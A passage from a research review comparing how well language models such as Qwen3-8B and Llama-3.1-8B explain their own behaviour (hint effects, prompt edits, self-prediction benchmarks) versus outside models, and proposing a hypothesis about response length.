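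The refusal task was harder to learn. Another model had to judge whether each free-text reply was a refusal, and switches to refusal were so rare in the training data that the trained model never learned to predict them. On the hint task, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in four more models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the larger Qwen3-32B.

The original Qwen explained itself correctly only 14–18% of the time when the researchers showed it a few examples instead of fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model how to give such explanations, but the training data contained no information about which of its answers had changed.

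Without the drift term, the result reversed, and the trained model's explanations fitted the original better than they fitted the trained model. The trained model's behaviour also changed much more. By the end of training, it gave the same pair of answers as the original on about 54% of questions, compared with 86% with the term. A model can therefore score highly for explaining a frozen target even when its explanations no longer describe its own behaviour accurately.

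### A control for easier behaviour

The researchers found no sign that the trained model scored better on itself because its new behaviour was simpler. If it had stopped following hints altogether, for example, it could always have correctly predicted that its answer would stay the same. But it still changed its answer on some questions and not on others, in roughly the same proportions as the original model, and it predicted both outcomes well.

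To test whether the new behaviour was simpler in less obvious ways, the researchers trained another copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's answers and on correct explanations of them. If the new behaviour were easier to learn, this outside explainer should have scored above 78.5%.

| Explainer | Model it explains | Explanations exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Original Qwen | 78.5% |
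| Outside explainer | Trained model | 78.5% |
| Trained model | Itself | about 88% |

The outside explainer did no better than the trained model did when explaining the original, and about 10 percentage points worse than the trained model did when explaining itself. The outside explainer also described its own behaviour better than the behaviour it had learned to explain.

This is strong evidence of an own-model advantage. Both explainers started from the same weights and the task uses only text, so differences in general ability, architecture or activation format can't account for the gap. The outside explainer even had better training data, because the explanations it learned from described the trained model's current behaviour, while the trained model had learned from explanations of its predecessor.

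The advantage may still come from self-simulation, because even a near-copy answers some questions differently. Self-simulation may also be why Qwen explained its own behaviour better than Llama did. Such an advantage would still be useful, since the explanations would stay up to date without new training data.

### How close the training explanations must be

Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations follow a model's own behaviour when the training explanations stay close enough to that behaviour throughout training. They varied λ and found that the explanations began to fit the trained model better than they fit the original model once λ reached about 0.005. The two models' behaviour also became much more alike at about that value.

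In that experiment, the training explanations came from the original model, so a model that behaved like the original also behaved as the explanations described. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the explanations at every step of training so that a fixed share correctly described the model's current behaviour and the rest were randomly chosen wrong answers. When at least 70% were correct, the model described itself better than it described the original. At 60% or less, it described neither well. Its behaviour differed from the original's by about the same amount throughout, so closeness to the original did not cause the change in results.

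The 70% threshold probably doesn't apply generally, since the researchers made the adjustments at each training step five times larger than usual. They did this because the wrong explanations did little harm at the usual size. The experiment also provides little evidence about why a model would describe itself when its training explanations consistently describe another model, because random errors do not describe any model.

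A further experiment tested that case by training Qwen on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of examples, well below the threshold. Even when every training explanation described Llama, Qwen's explanations fitted its own current behaviour better than they fitted Llama or the original Qwen. However, Qwen's score for explaining itself fell from 88% to 69%. A plausible reason is that "report what you would answer" is an easier rule to learn than Llama's answers to thousands of exam questions, and it matches the training explanations about half the time.

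*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training that changes a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour from training that changes its behaviour to fit its descriptions. The experiment with Llama suggests that the descriptions changed. Qwen's answers matched the original Qwen's on about 80% of questions and Llama's on about 55%, no matter how many of the explanations came from Llama. If the explanations had been changing Qwen's behaviour, its answers should have become more like Llama's.

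In a conference abstract, Guo and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs "only when" the training explanations stay similar enough to the model's behaviour. The full paper includes evidence against this, so similarity is at most part of the explanation. Larger adjustments at each training step made the model's behaviour drift further from the original, which should have weakened the effect. But the gap between the two scores widened, because the score for explaining the original fell faster than the other. When the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the effect appeared only if that set was large enough, and differences in drift did not fully explain why.

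### When other training changes the behaviour

Developers usually train a model on many kinds of data, some of which may change behaviour they wanted to keep. In 2024, Binder and colleagues used synthetic tasks to test whether a model's predictions about itself still match its behaviour after such changes. Guo and colleagues later ran this test on a model's explanations, by adding other training data that contained no explanations.

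Qwen learned answers to nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", while also learning to explain how hints affected its answers to real exam questions. It then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned. A model without the nonsense training could predict these effects only at chance.

This comparison doesn't test for privileged access, because the outsider had never seen the nonsense answers. If Qwen has learned that the label is C, it can report C as it would any other fact. Another model that had learned the same answers might do just as well.

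The researchers also tried new nonsense questions that Qwen had not learned answers to. Qwen usually followed the hint, and without it chose almost at random. To explain itself, it had to name the arbitrary option it would have picked without the hint, and it was right 79.8% of the time. It couldn't have done this from memorised answers, so the result is better evidence that its explanations draw on whatever produces its choices. A second model with the same nonsense training would be a good comparison, because it would probably make different arbitrary choices.

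In four further tests, the added data was more like what developers use. It included real conversations with users, warm and empathetic replies that make a model more inclined to agree with people, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. Each time, the model's behaviour changed, and its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the original behaviour. It also explained its new behaviour better than a model that had received only the explanation training.

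A developer could use this to find out what a round of training had changed, as long as the explanation training had included the right question. Each model learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of cue, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Karvonen and colleagues call such settings narrow, and cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

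### Whether explanation and answer share a computation

Guo and colleagues suspect that the part of the model that reports its behaviour learns to reuse the computation that produces the behaviour. They tested this with activation patching on pairs of exam questions that had the same hint. Removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question in each pair but not to the other. The researchers copied activations from one question's run into the other's, one layer and token at a time. They measured how far each patch moved the model's answer, and separately how far it moved its explanation:

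effect = (score after the patch − score before) / (score in the run the activations came from − score before)

The score here is the number the model computes for a possible output before converting it into a probability. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the output of the other run.

Across all the patches, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at .89. In the model trained without the drift term, the correlation was .53, and in the original Qwen it was .20. The figure for the original Qwen is not very informative, because that model could hardly explain itself. The model trained without the drift term is a better comparison, since it had learned to explain the original to some extent.

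The .89 is for the answer with the hint, but the explanation also has to state what the model would answer without it. For that answer, the effects were at most about half as large. The answer and explanation changed together when the patch came from a question whose answer would change, but not when it came from one whose answer would stay the same. Guo and colleagues could not explain the difference, though they note that this version of the test was noisier.

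Even a perfect correlation could arise in two ways. The model might work out its answer and then use that answer to write the explanation. Or the answer and the explanation might depend separately on an earlier step, such as recognising that Jupiter is the largest planet, so that changing that step would change both. To tell the two apart, researchers could alter only the late calculations that turn the model's representation of the question into an answer letter, and see whether the explanation changed too.

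*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) provides similar evidence. Qwen3-32B was trained to choose on behalf of characters with random preferences, as in the study with Macbeth's condos, but never to report those preferences. Early in training, its choices already correlated .82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only .25 with the weights it was using. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83. Learning to choose therefore does not automatically make a model's reports accurate.

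Atkinson and colleagues then taught new characters to both the early and the late version by training a small set of added weights for each character. They estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the similarity of the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Across 32 pairs of models, similarity averaged .34 for models with accurate reports and .08 for those with inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than those with inaccurate reports to recover the same share of the effect.

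So choosing and reporting seem to share more internal processing in models that report accurately. But the shared part could be learned information about the character's tastes, as it could have been with Macbeth. The scores for the two groups also overlapped, and some models reported accurately despite low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but does not come from the process it describes.

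## Two tests of 2026 that found no consistent advantage for self-explanation

In the hint experiments, the researchers chose the cues in advance, but people ordinarily tend to ask for an explanation when a model has done something odd and nobody knows which part of the prompt caused it. Two studies from August 2026 cover a much wider range of questions. In both, models learned to predict their own behaviour better, but they had no consistent advantage over other models at predicting that behaviour.

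### Finding behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline to find odd behaviour and its causes. It gives a target model thousands of prompts, mostly from people's conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a response shows the behaviour, then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. The target gives 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and another model answers the same question about each response.

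In the case of the number-generating code, Gemma traced each step of the arithmetic correctly and then usually misstated the range anyway. Opus tested the parameter names and several rival explanations:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Label for the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | Changes the behaviour |
| Rename only "max" to "a" | 17% | Changes the behaviour |
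| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | Left out |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% | No effect |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% | No effect |

The names are the best explanation for the error. It persisted when the surrounding code was removed, and even when a comment spelled out what the parameters did.

The last column shows how an experiment becomes a question with a known answer. The researchers write a *claim* that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count it as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out anything in between, which limits the effect of chance. The false claims are not obviously false, because Opus considered each of those edits worth testing.

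One of the behaviours closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its reasoning trace it cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Training models on the results

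The researchers then trained two models to judge claims about themselves, Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Half of the claims were true. In each example, the model saw a conversation in which it had behaved unexpectedly, followed by a claim about an edit, and answered yes or no. Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, but the larger model had investigated itself, so its improvement is less likely to have come from imitating a stronger model.

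Both models became better at judging claims from new investigations. Some of these investigations used a different kind of prompt, taken from staged conversations in which another model tested the target's conduct. The models also became better at predicting the effect of hints, which the training had not targeted. One hint test added the user's opinion to a Reddit post about somebody's behaviour, and the other added a suggested answer to an exam question.

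The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether removing the hint would change the target's answer. These figures are calculated from the published error rates, and guessing would score 50%. The last column shows results for Claude Opus 4.8, a newer Anthropic model, which read the same conversations but had no training on either target.

| Target and hint | Target before training | Target after training | Opus 4.8 |
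|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion on a post | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion on a post | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Qwen3-8B beat Opus on opinions but not on exam questions, where a model that knows the subject can do well without knowing anything about the target. The hints pointed to random options, including the right one, and if the target gave the right answer after a correct hint, it would probably have given that answer anyway.

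The larger Qwen rarely answered "yes" when asked whether a hint had mattered, even after training. It may still have given "yes" a higher probability when the hint had mattered, which accuracy would not measure. The researchers therefore also used *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores .5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

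Suppose a predictor gives probabilities of .9 and .5 to the two edits in the table that changed Gemma's behaviour, and .6 and .2 to the two that had no effect. There are four ways to pair an edit that changed the behaviour with one that didn't. The predictor gives the higher probability to the edit that changed the behaviour in three of the four pairs, but not in the pair with .5 and .6, so its AUROC is .75.

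### Qwen and Llama with the same training data

Karvonen and colleagues tested for an own-model advantage using a design from Binder and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B (the *self-trained* model) on claims about itself and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the *cross-trained* model) on the same claims about Qwen. They also reversed the roles, training both models on claims about Llama. All four training runs used 23,944 examples and the same settings.

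The researchers tested the models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. On both sets, the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one. Li and colleagues had used the same two models in their hint experiment, in which Qwen had a large advantage in explaining itself.

The cross-trained model saw thousands of experiments on the target, and for each new claim it also saw the conversation in which the target had behaved unexpectedly. This is much more information than the donors had in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

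The researchers also trained a version of Qwen with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, similar to the one Guo and colleagues used. Its behaviour on ordinary prompts barely changed, but its predictions did not improve. The experiment was preliminary and did not include a cross-trained model, but it suggests that drift was not limiting Qwen's predictions.

### A stronger model that only reads the conversation

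Opus 4.8, another outsider, is more capable than either target, but it had not been trained on their behaviour and saw only the conversation and the claim. On every set of claims from new investigations, the trained models' AUROC was within .03 of Opus's.

After training on tens of thousands of examples of its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of an edit about as well as Opus, a stronger model that had seen none of them. Someone who wanted only those predictions could have asked Opus instead of training Qwen to explain itself.

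The two models may have reached equal scores using different information. Opus may be better at working out the effect of an edit, while Qwen may have more information about its own habits. There is some evidence for this. Before the main tests, the researchers removed claims about behaviour with no concrete cause, along with edits that changed several things at once or had effects they could not reproduce. When they put these claims back, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, by .015 for Qwen3-8B and .033 for the larger Qwen.

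Most of that lead came from behaviour with vague causes, such as calling a character Sarah and then switching to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. On claims about such behaviour, the trained Qwen3-8B scored .848 and Opus .822. Opus can't easily work out such habits by reasoning about the prompt, but Qwen had seen many examples of them in training. The lead may therefore come from the training data, and a cross-trained Llama might have it too.

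### Tools that read activations

An outsider can also use information from inside the target. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools for reading activations. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. The sparse autoencoder lists the active features, each with a short description. For each claim, the predictor could use one of these tools up to five times. The target in this table is Gemma-3-27B, and the scores are AUROC:

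| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .814 | .810 | .808 | .812 |
| GPT-5.5 | .819 | .810 | .812 | .809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .793 | .784 | .654 | .746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was similar when Qwen3-8B was the target, and when the researchers allowed more uses of each tool or rewrote the instructions.

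The tools did sometimes lead a predictor to the right answer. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. The predictor had to estimate the chance that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the conversation alone, the predictor's estimate was 50%. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from those that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 25%, and Gemma did not change its recommendation.

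In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing the default stopped the behaviour. The predictor had rated this outcome slightly more likely than not. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so the predictor attributed Gemma's choice to xqc's fame and wrongly predicted that the edit would make no difference.

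The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never stated that the first caused the second. The autoencoder's output stated this causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say the activations may not contain the link, or the tools may fail to find it.

This leaves open whether Gemma's activations contain useful information that the conversation lacks. If the tools had helped, that would have shown that the activations do contain such information, and the target might have been able to use it to explain itself. The researchers also did not let the predictors change any activations, because that would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The test therefore provides little evidence about activation patching.

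### When the explanation is in prose

A yes-or-no prediction is only useful if someone has already thought of the right edit. The researchers therefore also trained the two Qwen models to write free-text reports naming the causes of their own behaviour and the edits that would demonstrate those causes. They used a simulatability test, in which predictors judged claims with and without the target's explanation.

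Before training, the explanations did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models' explanations contained confident, specific claims about what various edits would do, and many were wrong. The wrong claims did more harm to strong predictors, which could often have reached the right answer from the conversation alone. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations helped the strongest predictors least, though even those predictors improved slightly in their study.

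The larger Qwen did better when the researchers asked why it had given a particular answer after a hint. A correct explanation had to cite the hint if the hint had changed the answer, and not otherwise. Training raised Qwen's average accuracy across exam questions and Reddit posts from 59% to 68%, while Opus scored 64%. On the Reddit posts, Opus attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time and scored 50%, while Qwen scored 65%. On this test, Qwen explained its own answers better than a stronger model did, but only Qwen had been trained for the task, and no cross-trained model was tested.

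Qwen3-8B learned to attribute its answers to the hint, but it did so about as often when the hint had made no difference. On the Reddit posts, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had affected the answer and 82% of cases where it had not.

### Nine kinds of question about oneself

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested a broader ability that they call self-modelling. A model has this ability to the extent that its reports about its behaviour are correct, wherever the information comes from. Their benchmark uses maths problems, programming tasks, potentially harmful requests and questions about social stereotypes. It has nine tasks:

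| What the model has to report | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer | Yes or no |
| How likely an edit is to change its answer | Probability |
| How likely it is to answer correctly | Probability |
| How confident it said it was in an earlier answer | Probability |
| How likely its response is to have a feature, such as a loop in its code | Probability |
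| Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | Multiple choice |
| Which part of the prompt affects its answer most | Multiple choice |
| What its full response would be | Free text |
| An edit that would change its answer | Free text |

In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers then added a note saying that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one less than the correct figure. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its answer in 3.

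In separate sessions, each of the three models predicted that it would ignore the note and trust the arithmetic. This was right for Claude but wrong for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which had therefore described Claude's behaviour better than their own. The result fits Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves, but it is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate a failure.

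### Comparing a model with a fixed guess

A model can score well on such questions without knowing anything about the particular case. Suppose that edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time. If it always predicts no change, it will be right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a *dummy predictor*, which gives the same reply to every question in a task:

skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

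The model that always predicts no change has a skill of 0, and one that is right 97% of the time has a skill of 0.02. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the dummy predictor gives the answer that is most often correct for that model.

A report of a probability scores 1 minus the square of its error. Claude Opus 4.7 once gave a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of standard functions, but only one of five samples did. Its score was 1 − (.92 − .20)², or about .48. For these reports, the dummy predictor always gives the average of the true rates. This makes it harder to beat, because the average comes from the model's actual behaviour and the model isn't told what it is.

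For the two free-text tasks, however, the dummy predictor scores zero, so a model that predicts its full response gets credit for any resemblance to the real one, even if every other model would have written something similar. These two tasks therefore raise the average skill over all nine tasks. None of the 18 models in the main comparison averaged above .147.

### Whether training improved self-knowledge

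Zeng and colleagues trained three models with *reinforcement learning*, which makes replies that earn a reward more likely. A reply could earn up to 1 point for accuracy and another 0.5 for using the requested format. The training questions came from about 100 public datasets, none of which were in the benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published scores, leave out the two free-text tasks.

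| Model | Nine tasks, before | Nine tasks, after | Seven tasks, before | Seven tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −.007 | .092 | −.104 | .000 |
| Qwen3-8B | .108 | .120 | −.013 | −.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .080 | .127 | −.027 | −.001 |

All three models improved. But on the seven tasks where the dummy predictor is a meaningful baseline, they started out worse than it on average and ended up matching it. They beat it on some tasks, such as choosing which of three edits would change their answers, and did worse on others.

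Some of the improvement came from better formatting. The benchmark gives the lowest possible score to a reply that a program cannot read, and GPT-OSS often ran out of space while reasoning, before it gave an answer. The researchers estimated that more accurate reports accounted for 88% of the gain in raw score for Qwen, which gained the least, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS. Much of the apparent improvement in those two models' self-knowledge therefore came from learning to give answers in a readable format.

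### When ability hides self-knowledge

Zeng and colleagues also trained models to estimate how likely an edit is to change an answer, then had them explain each other's behaviour. Llama did not consistently explain its own behaviour better than Qwen did, and Qwen could even do better. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it is explaining itself.

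A stronger model can win in this way even if the weaker one does have self-knowledge. Suppose general ability is worth 6 points to Qwen and 2 to Llama, whichever model they explain, and self-knowledge is worth another 2 points to each:

| Explainer | Score on Llama's behaviour | Score on Qwen's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen | 6 | 8 |

Qwen beats Llama on both targets. If we looked only at the scores on Llama's behaviour, we would think that Llama had no self-knowledge. To cancel out the difference in ability, we need all four scores:

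own-model advantage = [(4 + 8) − (2 + 6)] / 2 = 2

This recovers the 2 points, as long as ability helps equally with both targets. Qwen's success in explaining Llama therefore shows that Qwen's greater ability helps more in that test than any self-knowledge Llama has, not that Llama lacks self-knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues' result is harder to explain away. If Qwen had been the more able model and had also had an advantage in explaining itself, it should have explained its own behaviour much better than Llama did. But the two models tied on both targets, as we would expect if they were equally able and neither had such an advantage.

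For Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, Zeng and colleagues did find an own-model advantage:

| Explainer | Skill on Qwen's behaviour | Skill on GPT-OSS's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .129 | .085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .067 | .125 |

Each model explained itself better than the other explained it. The same calculation gives an average advantage of .051, which is large compared with the gains from training.

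It is less clear what the advantage consists of. The comparison probably covers all nine tasks, although the researchers present the scores as skill at estimating how likely an answer is to change. The two models' scores for explaining themselves are the same as their nine-task averages elsewhere in the paper, and their skill on the estimation task alone was only −.025 and .006. If so, the two free-text tasks account for more than 90% of each model's score for explaining itself.

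An own-model advantage is unsurprising on those tasks. Qwen can predict what it would write by writing it, and the result will resemble Qwen's usual style more than GPT-OSS's output would. Such self-simulation would not require Qwen to know why it writes as it does.

### How much the null results exclude

The result from Karvonen and colleagues is good evidence against a large own-model advantage for these two models on these claims, but it doesn't exclude a small one. The comparison of the trained Qwen3-8B with Opus on the same 1,497 claims had a margin of error of about ±.02. The comparison with the cross-trained Llama probably has a similar margin, so an advantage of .01 could easily go undetected. An advantage anywhere near as large as the one Li and colleagues found with hints should have been obvious.

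All the models in these cross-model tests were small. The largest, GPT-OSS-20B, has about 20 billion weights, and the others have about 8 billion. Karvonen and colleagues trained a model with 397 billion, but did not train another model on the same claims for comparison. A larger model might have more self-knowledge, or it might just be better at guessing how models behave, and we could not tell which from its score alone.

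Two pairings are also too few to show how common an own-model advantage is. Zeng and colleagues included Qwen3-8B in both pairs, and each target had an advantage over the outsider in only one of them. Whether a model has an advantage may depend on which outsider it is compared with.

The choice of claims may also have made an advantage harder to find. Karvonen and colleagues compared the self-trained and cross-trained models only on claims that had passed their filters, which favoured behaviour with a concrete cause. If an outsider can see from the prompt why a model went wrong, self-knowledge is of little extra help. It seems most likely to help with arbitrary habits that an outsider can't work out, such as preferring one character's name to another. The researchers have released the unfiltered claims, so it would be fairly easy to run the comparison between Qwen and Llama on those too.

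## Why the results differ, and what a good explanation shows about internal processing

The table lists the main comparisons between a language model's explanations of itself and an outsider's. The study with Macbeth's condos is missing because it did not include an outsider's explanations. The sizes of the advantages can't be compared across rows because the studies scored explanations differently.

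| Study | What the models explained | Outsider | What the outsider had | What settled the truth | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of the target's next answer | Other models | Training on the same facts about the target | Running the target | Yes |
| Song and colleagues, language | Which of two sentences or words the target finds likelier | Near-copies, relatives and unrelated models | The same questions, no training | The target's probabilities | None over near-copies |
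| Song and colleagues, temperature | The target's temperature setting | Other models, and the target in a new session | The sentence and the request | The setting the researchers chose | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether the target would answer a question correctly | Other models | Training on the target's results | The answer key | Not consistent |
| Mayne and colleagues | The reasons for a verdict | Models from other families with the same verdict | The case, but no other verdicts | A predictor's accuracy | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
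| Hong and Roth | The reasoning behind an answer | Two other small models | The passage and the question | A predictor's accuracy | 0.5 to 5 points |
| Li and colleagues, features | What activates a feature | A near-copy, relatives and unrelated models | The feature and the same training | Reference descriptions and a simulator | Over unrelated models, not over the near-copy |
| Li and colleagues, patching | The effect of replacing an activation | Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B | The activation and the same training | Replacing the activation | 6.9 and 9.9 points |
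| Li and colleagues, hints | The effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B | The question, the hint and the same training | Running the target without the hint | 7.1 and 25.3 points |
| Guo and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | A copy of the original Qwen3-8B | Training on correct explanations of the target | Running the target without the hint | About 10 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change a natural behaviour | Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B | The conversation and the same training | Running the target on the edited prompt | None found |
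| Zeng and colleagues | Mainly the effect of edits on an answer | Other small models | The same questions | Repeated runs of the target | In one of two pairs |

No single column in the table explains the results in the last column. Shared beliefs could explain the results with swapped explanations, compatible activations could explain much of the result on features, and differences in ability could explain some of the uneven pairs. The grammar experiment shows that a model's apparent advantage can disappear when the other model is nearly a copy of it. None of this explains why Qwen and Llama give opposite results in two otherwise similar experiments.

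### The same two models with opposite results

Two groups each trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about one of the two models. Li and colleagues, who tested behaviour with hints, found that a model explained its own behaviour much better than the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues, who tested natural behaviour, found no such advantage.

The results conflict more since Li and colleagues revised their paper. In the first version, Qwen explained the effect of hints on Llama better than Llama did, but in the revised version, each model explains itself better than the other explains it. The last two columns score only whether the answer would change, out of 100, with both outcomes weighted equally.

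| Target | Explains itself, fully correct | Other model, fully correct | Explains itself, change only | Other model, change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 74.2 | 71.3 |

Combining all four scores to cancel out differences in ability gives an average advantage of 16.2 points for fully correct explanations and 9.7 points for correctly saying whether anything changed. The second figure is fairer to compare with the study of natural behaviour, where the question was only yes or no. Most of that 9.7-point advantage comes from Qwen, so the two studies' results differ mainly for Qwen. Qwen leads Llama by 16.5 points in explaining Qwen, while Llama leads by only 2.9 points in explaining Llama, which might be due to chance.

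They differ in at least six ways:

| | Hints | Natural behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the target writes | One letter | A full response to a user |
| How researchers measure its behaviour | Its most likely answer | How often the behaviour occurs in 10 responses for training or 30 for testing |
| Possible causes | One kind of hint, always in the same place | Anything in the prompt |
| What the explainer sees | The question and the hint | The whole conversation, including the target's response |
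| What the explainer reports | Whether the answer would change, and to which letter | Yes or no |
| Training examples | 12,642 | 23,944 |

Seeing the response helps an outside model more than it helps the target. In the hint task, Llama has to work out two of Qwen's answers, one with the hint and one without. Qwen can get both by answering the question each way. If both models can read Qwen's response, Llama no longer has to guess what Qwen did, and Qwen loses part of its advantage. But both still have to work out what Qwen would have done after the edit. Qwen should still do better at that if it can simulate itself, so the visible response probably isn't the whole explanation for the differing results.

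Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the variety of causes may matter. On this view, an explainer must learn how the target generally behaves before it can learn to use information that outsiders lack. It learns the general behaviour quickly when every example involves the same kind of hint. With thousands of different behaviours, even 23,944 examples may be too few. If so, an advantage should appear with more training data.

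The experiments with features count slightly against this idea, because the target's lead over Qwen was largest when both had little training data and narrowed as they got more. However, Qwen also had to learn to read another model's activations, which explainers that receive only text don't have to do.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that own-model advantages are fragile. They point out that Binder and colleagues found no such advantage with hints when comparing GPT-4o with Llama-3-70B. This is a good reason not to rely on one pair of models, but it doesn't explain why the advantage appears in some comparisons and not in others.

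The training may also have been too light. Karvonen and colleagues trained a set of added weights in a single pass through the data. Guo and colleagues found that explanations followed the model's own behaviour only if such a set was large enough. It is unclear whether Karvonen and colleagues' set was large enough, although training it improved both models' predictions considerably.

### A hypothesis about the length of the answer

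Self-simulation may give a model an advantage only when the behaviour is short enough for the model to work out internally before it commits to an explanation. This hypothesis fits many of these results, but none of the studies tested it.

A language model produces each token with one pass through its layers. In the hint task, the target's answer is a single letter, so one pass is enough to produce it. The explanation has to state the letter in the same format as the target's answer. When Qwen explains itself, it can therefore reuse the calculation that produces its answers.

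A natural behaviour may depend on hundreds of words, each of which affects the ones after it. For instance, whether Gemma misstates the range of a piece of code becomes clear only after it has written part of its explanation. A model that must immediately answer "yes" or "no" can't write out the response first, so it has to judge from the conversation and what it learned in training. Another model with the same training can do that too.

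A model can be wrong about a longer response when it predicts the response without writing it. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a function that finds the largest item in a list, and two of its five versions used an explicit loop. When the researchers added an instruction to introduce three helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", all five new versions used a loop. When asked, Claude wrongly predicted that the instruction would make no difference. It reasoned, sensibly, that it would probably keep its usual one-line solution and assign the variables without using them.

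The results of Guo and colleagues also fit. Trained models' explanations followed changes in their own behaviour more often when the behaviour was a short label, such as an exam answer or a verdict on a Reddit post, than when it was a refusal written out in full. But refusals were also harder to learn for other reasons, and a model often shows in its first few words that it is refusing.

Other evidence fits less well. Llama's answers to the exam questions are as short as Qwen's, yet Llama had almost no advantage in predicting whether they would change. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage with hints. The limit on length can't be strict either, because a model may settle part of a long response in advance. Karvonen and colleagues mention a published case in which a model, at the end of one line of verse, already represented a candidate rhyme for the end of the next.

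To test the hypothesis, researchers could keep the same two models, exam questions and hints, and change only whether the target writes nothing, one sentence or 200 words before its answer letter. For each length, they would train Qwen and Llama on the same explanations and hide the target's response from both. If the hypothesis is right, the own-model advantage will shrink as the target writes more.

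Longer answers also tend to vary more between runs, which makes them harder for anyone to predict. The researchers should therefore use only questions on which the target almost always chooses the same answer letter. They could then let both explainers draft an answer before explaining. If length prevented self-simulation, drafting should restore Qwen's advantage in explaining Qwen, because its drafts will resemble its real answers more than Llama's will.

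If the advantage stays the same at every length, the visible response or the variety of causes becomes a more likely explanation. The same experiment could test the first by showing both explainers the response, and the second by mixing many kinds of cue. An easier check would be to take the claims that Karvonen and colleagues have released, sort them by how early the behaviour appears in the response, and see whether Qwen has an advantage on the earliest ones.

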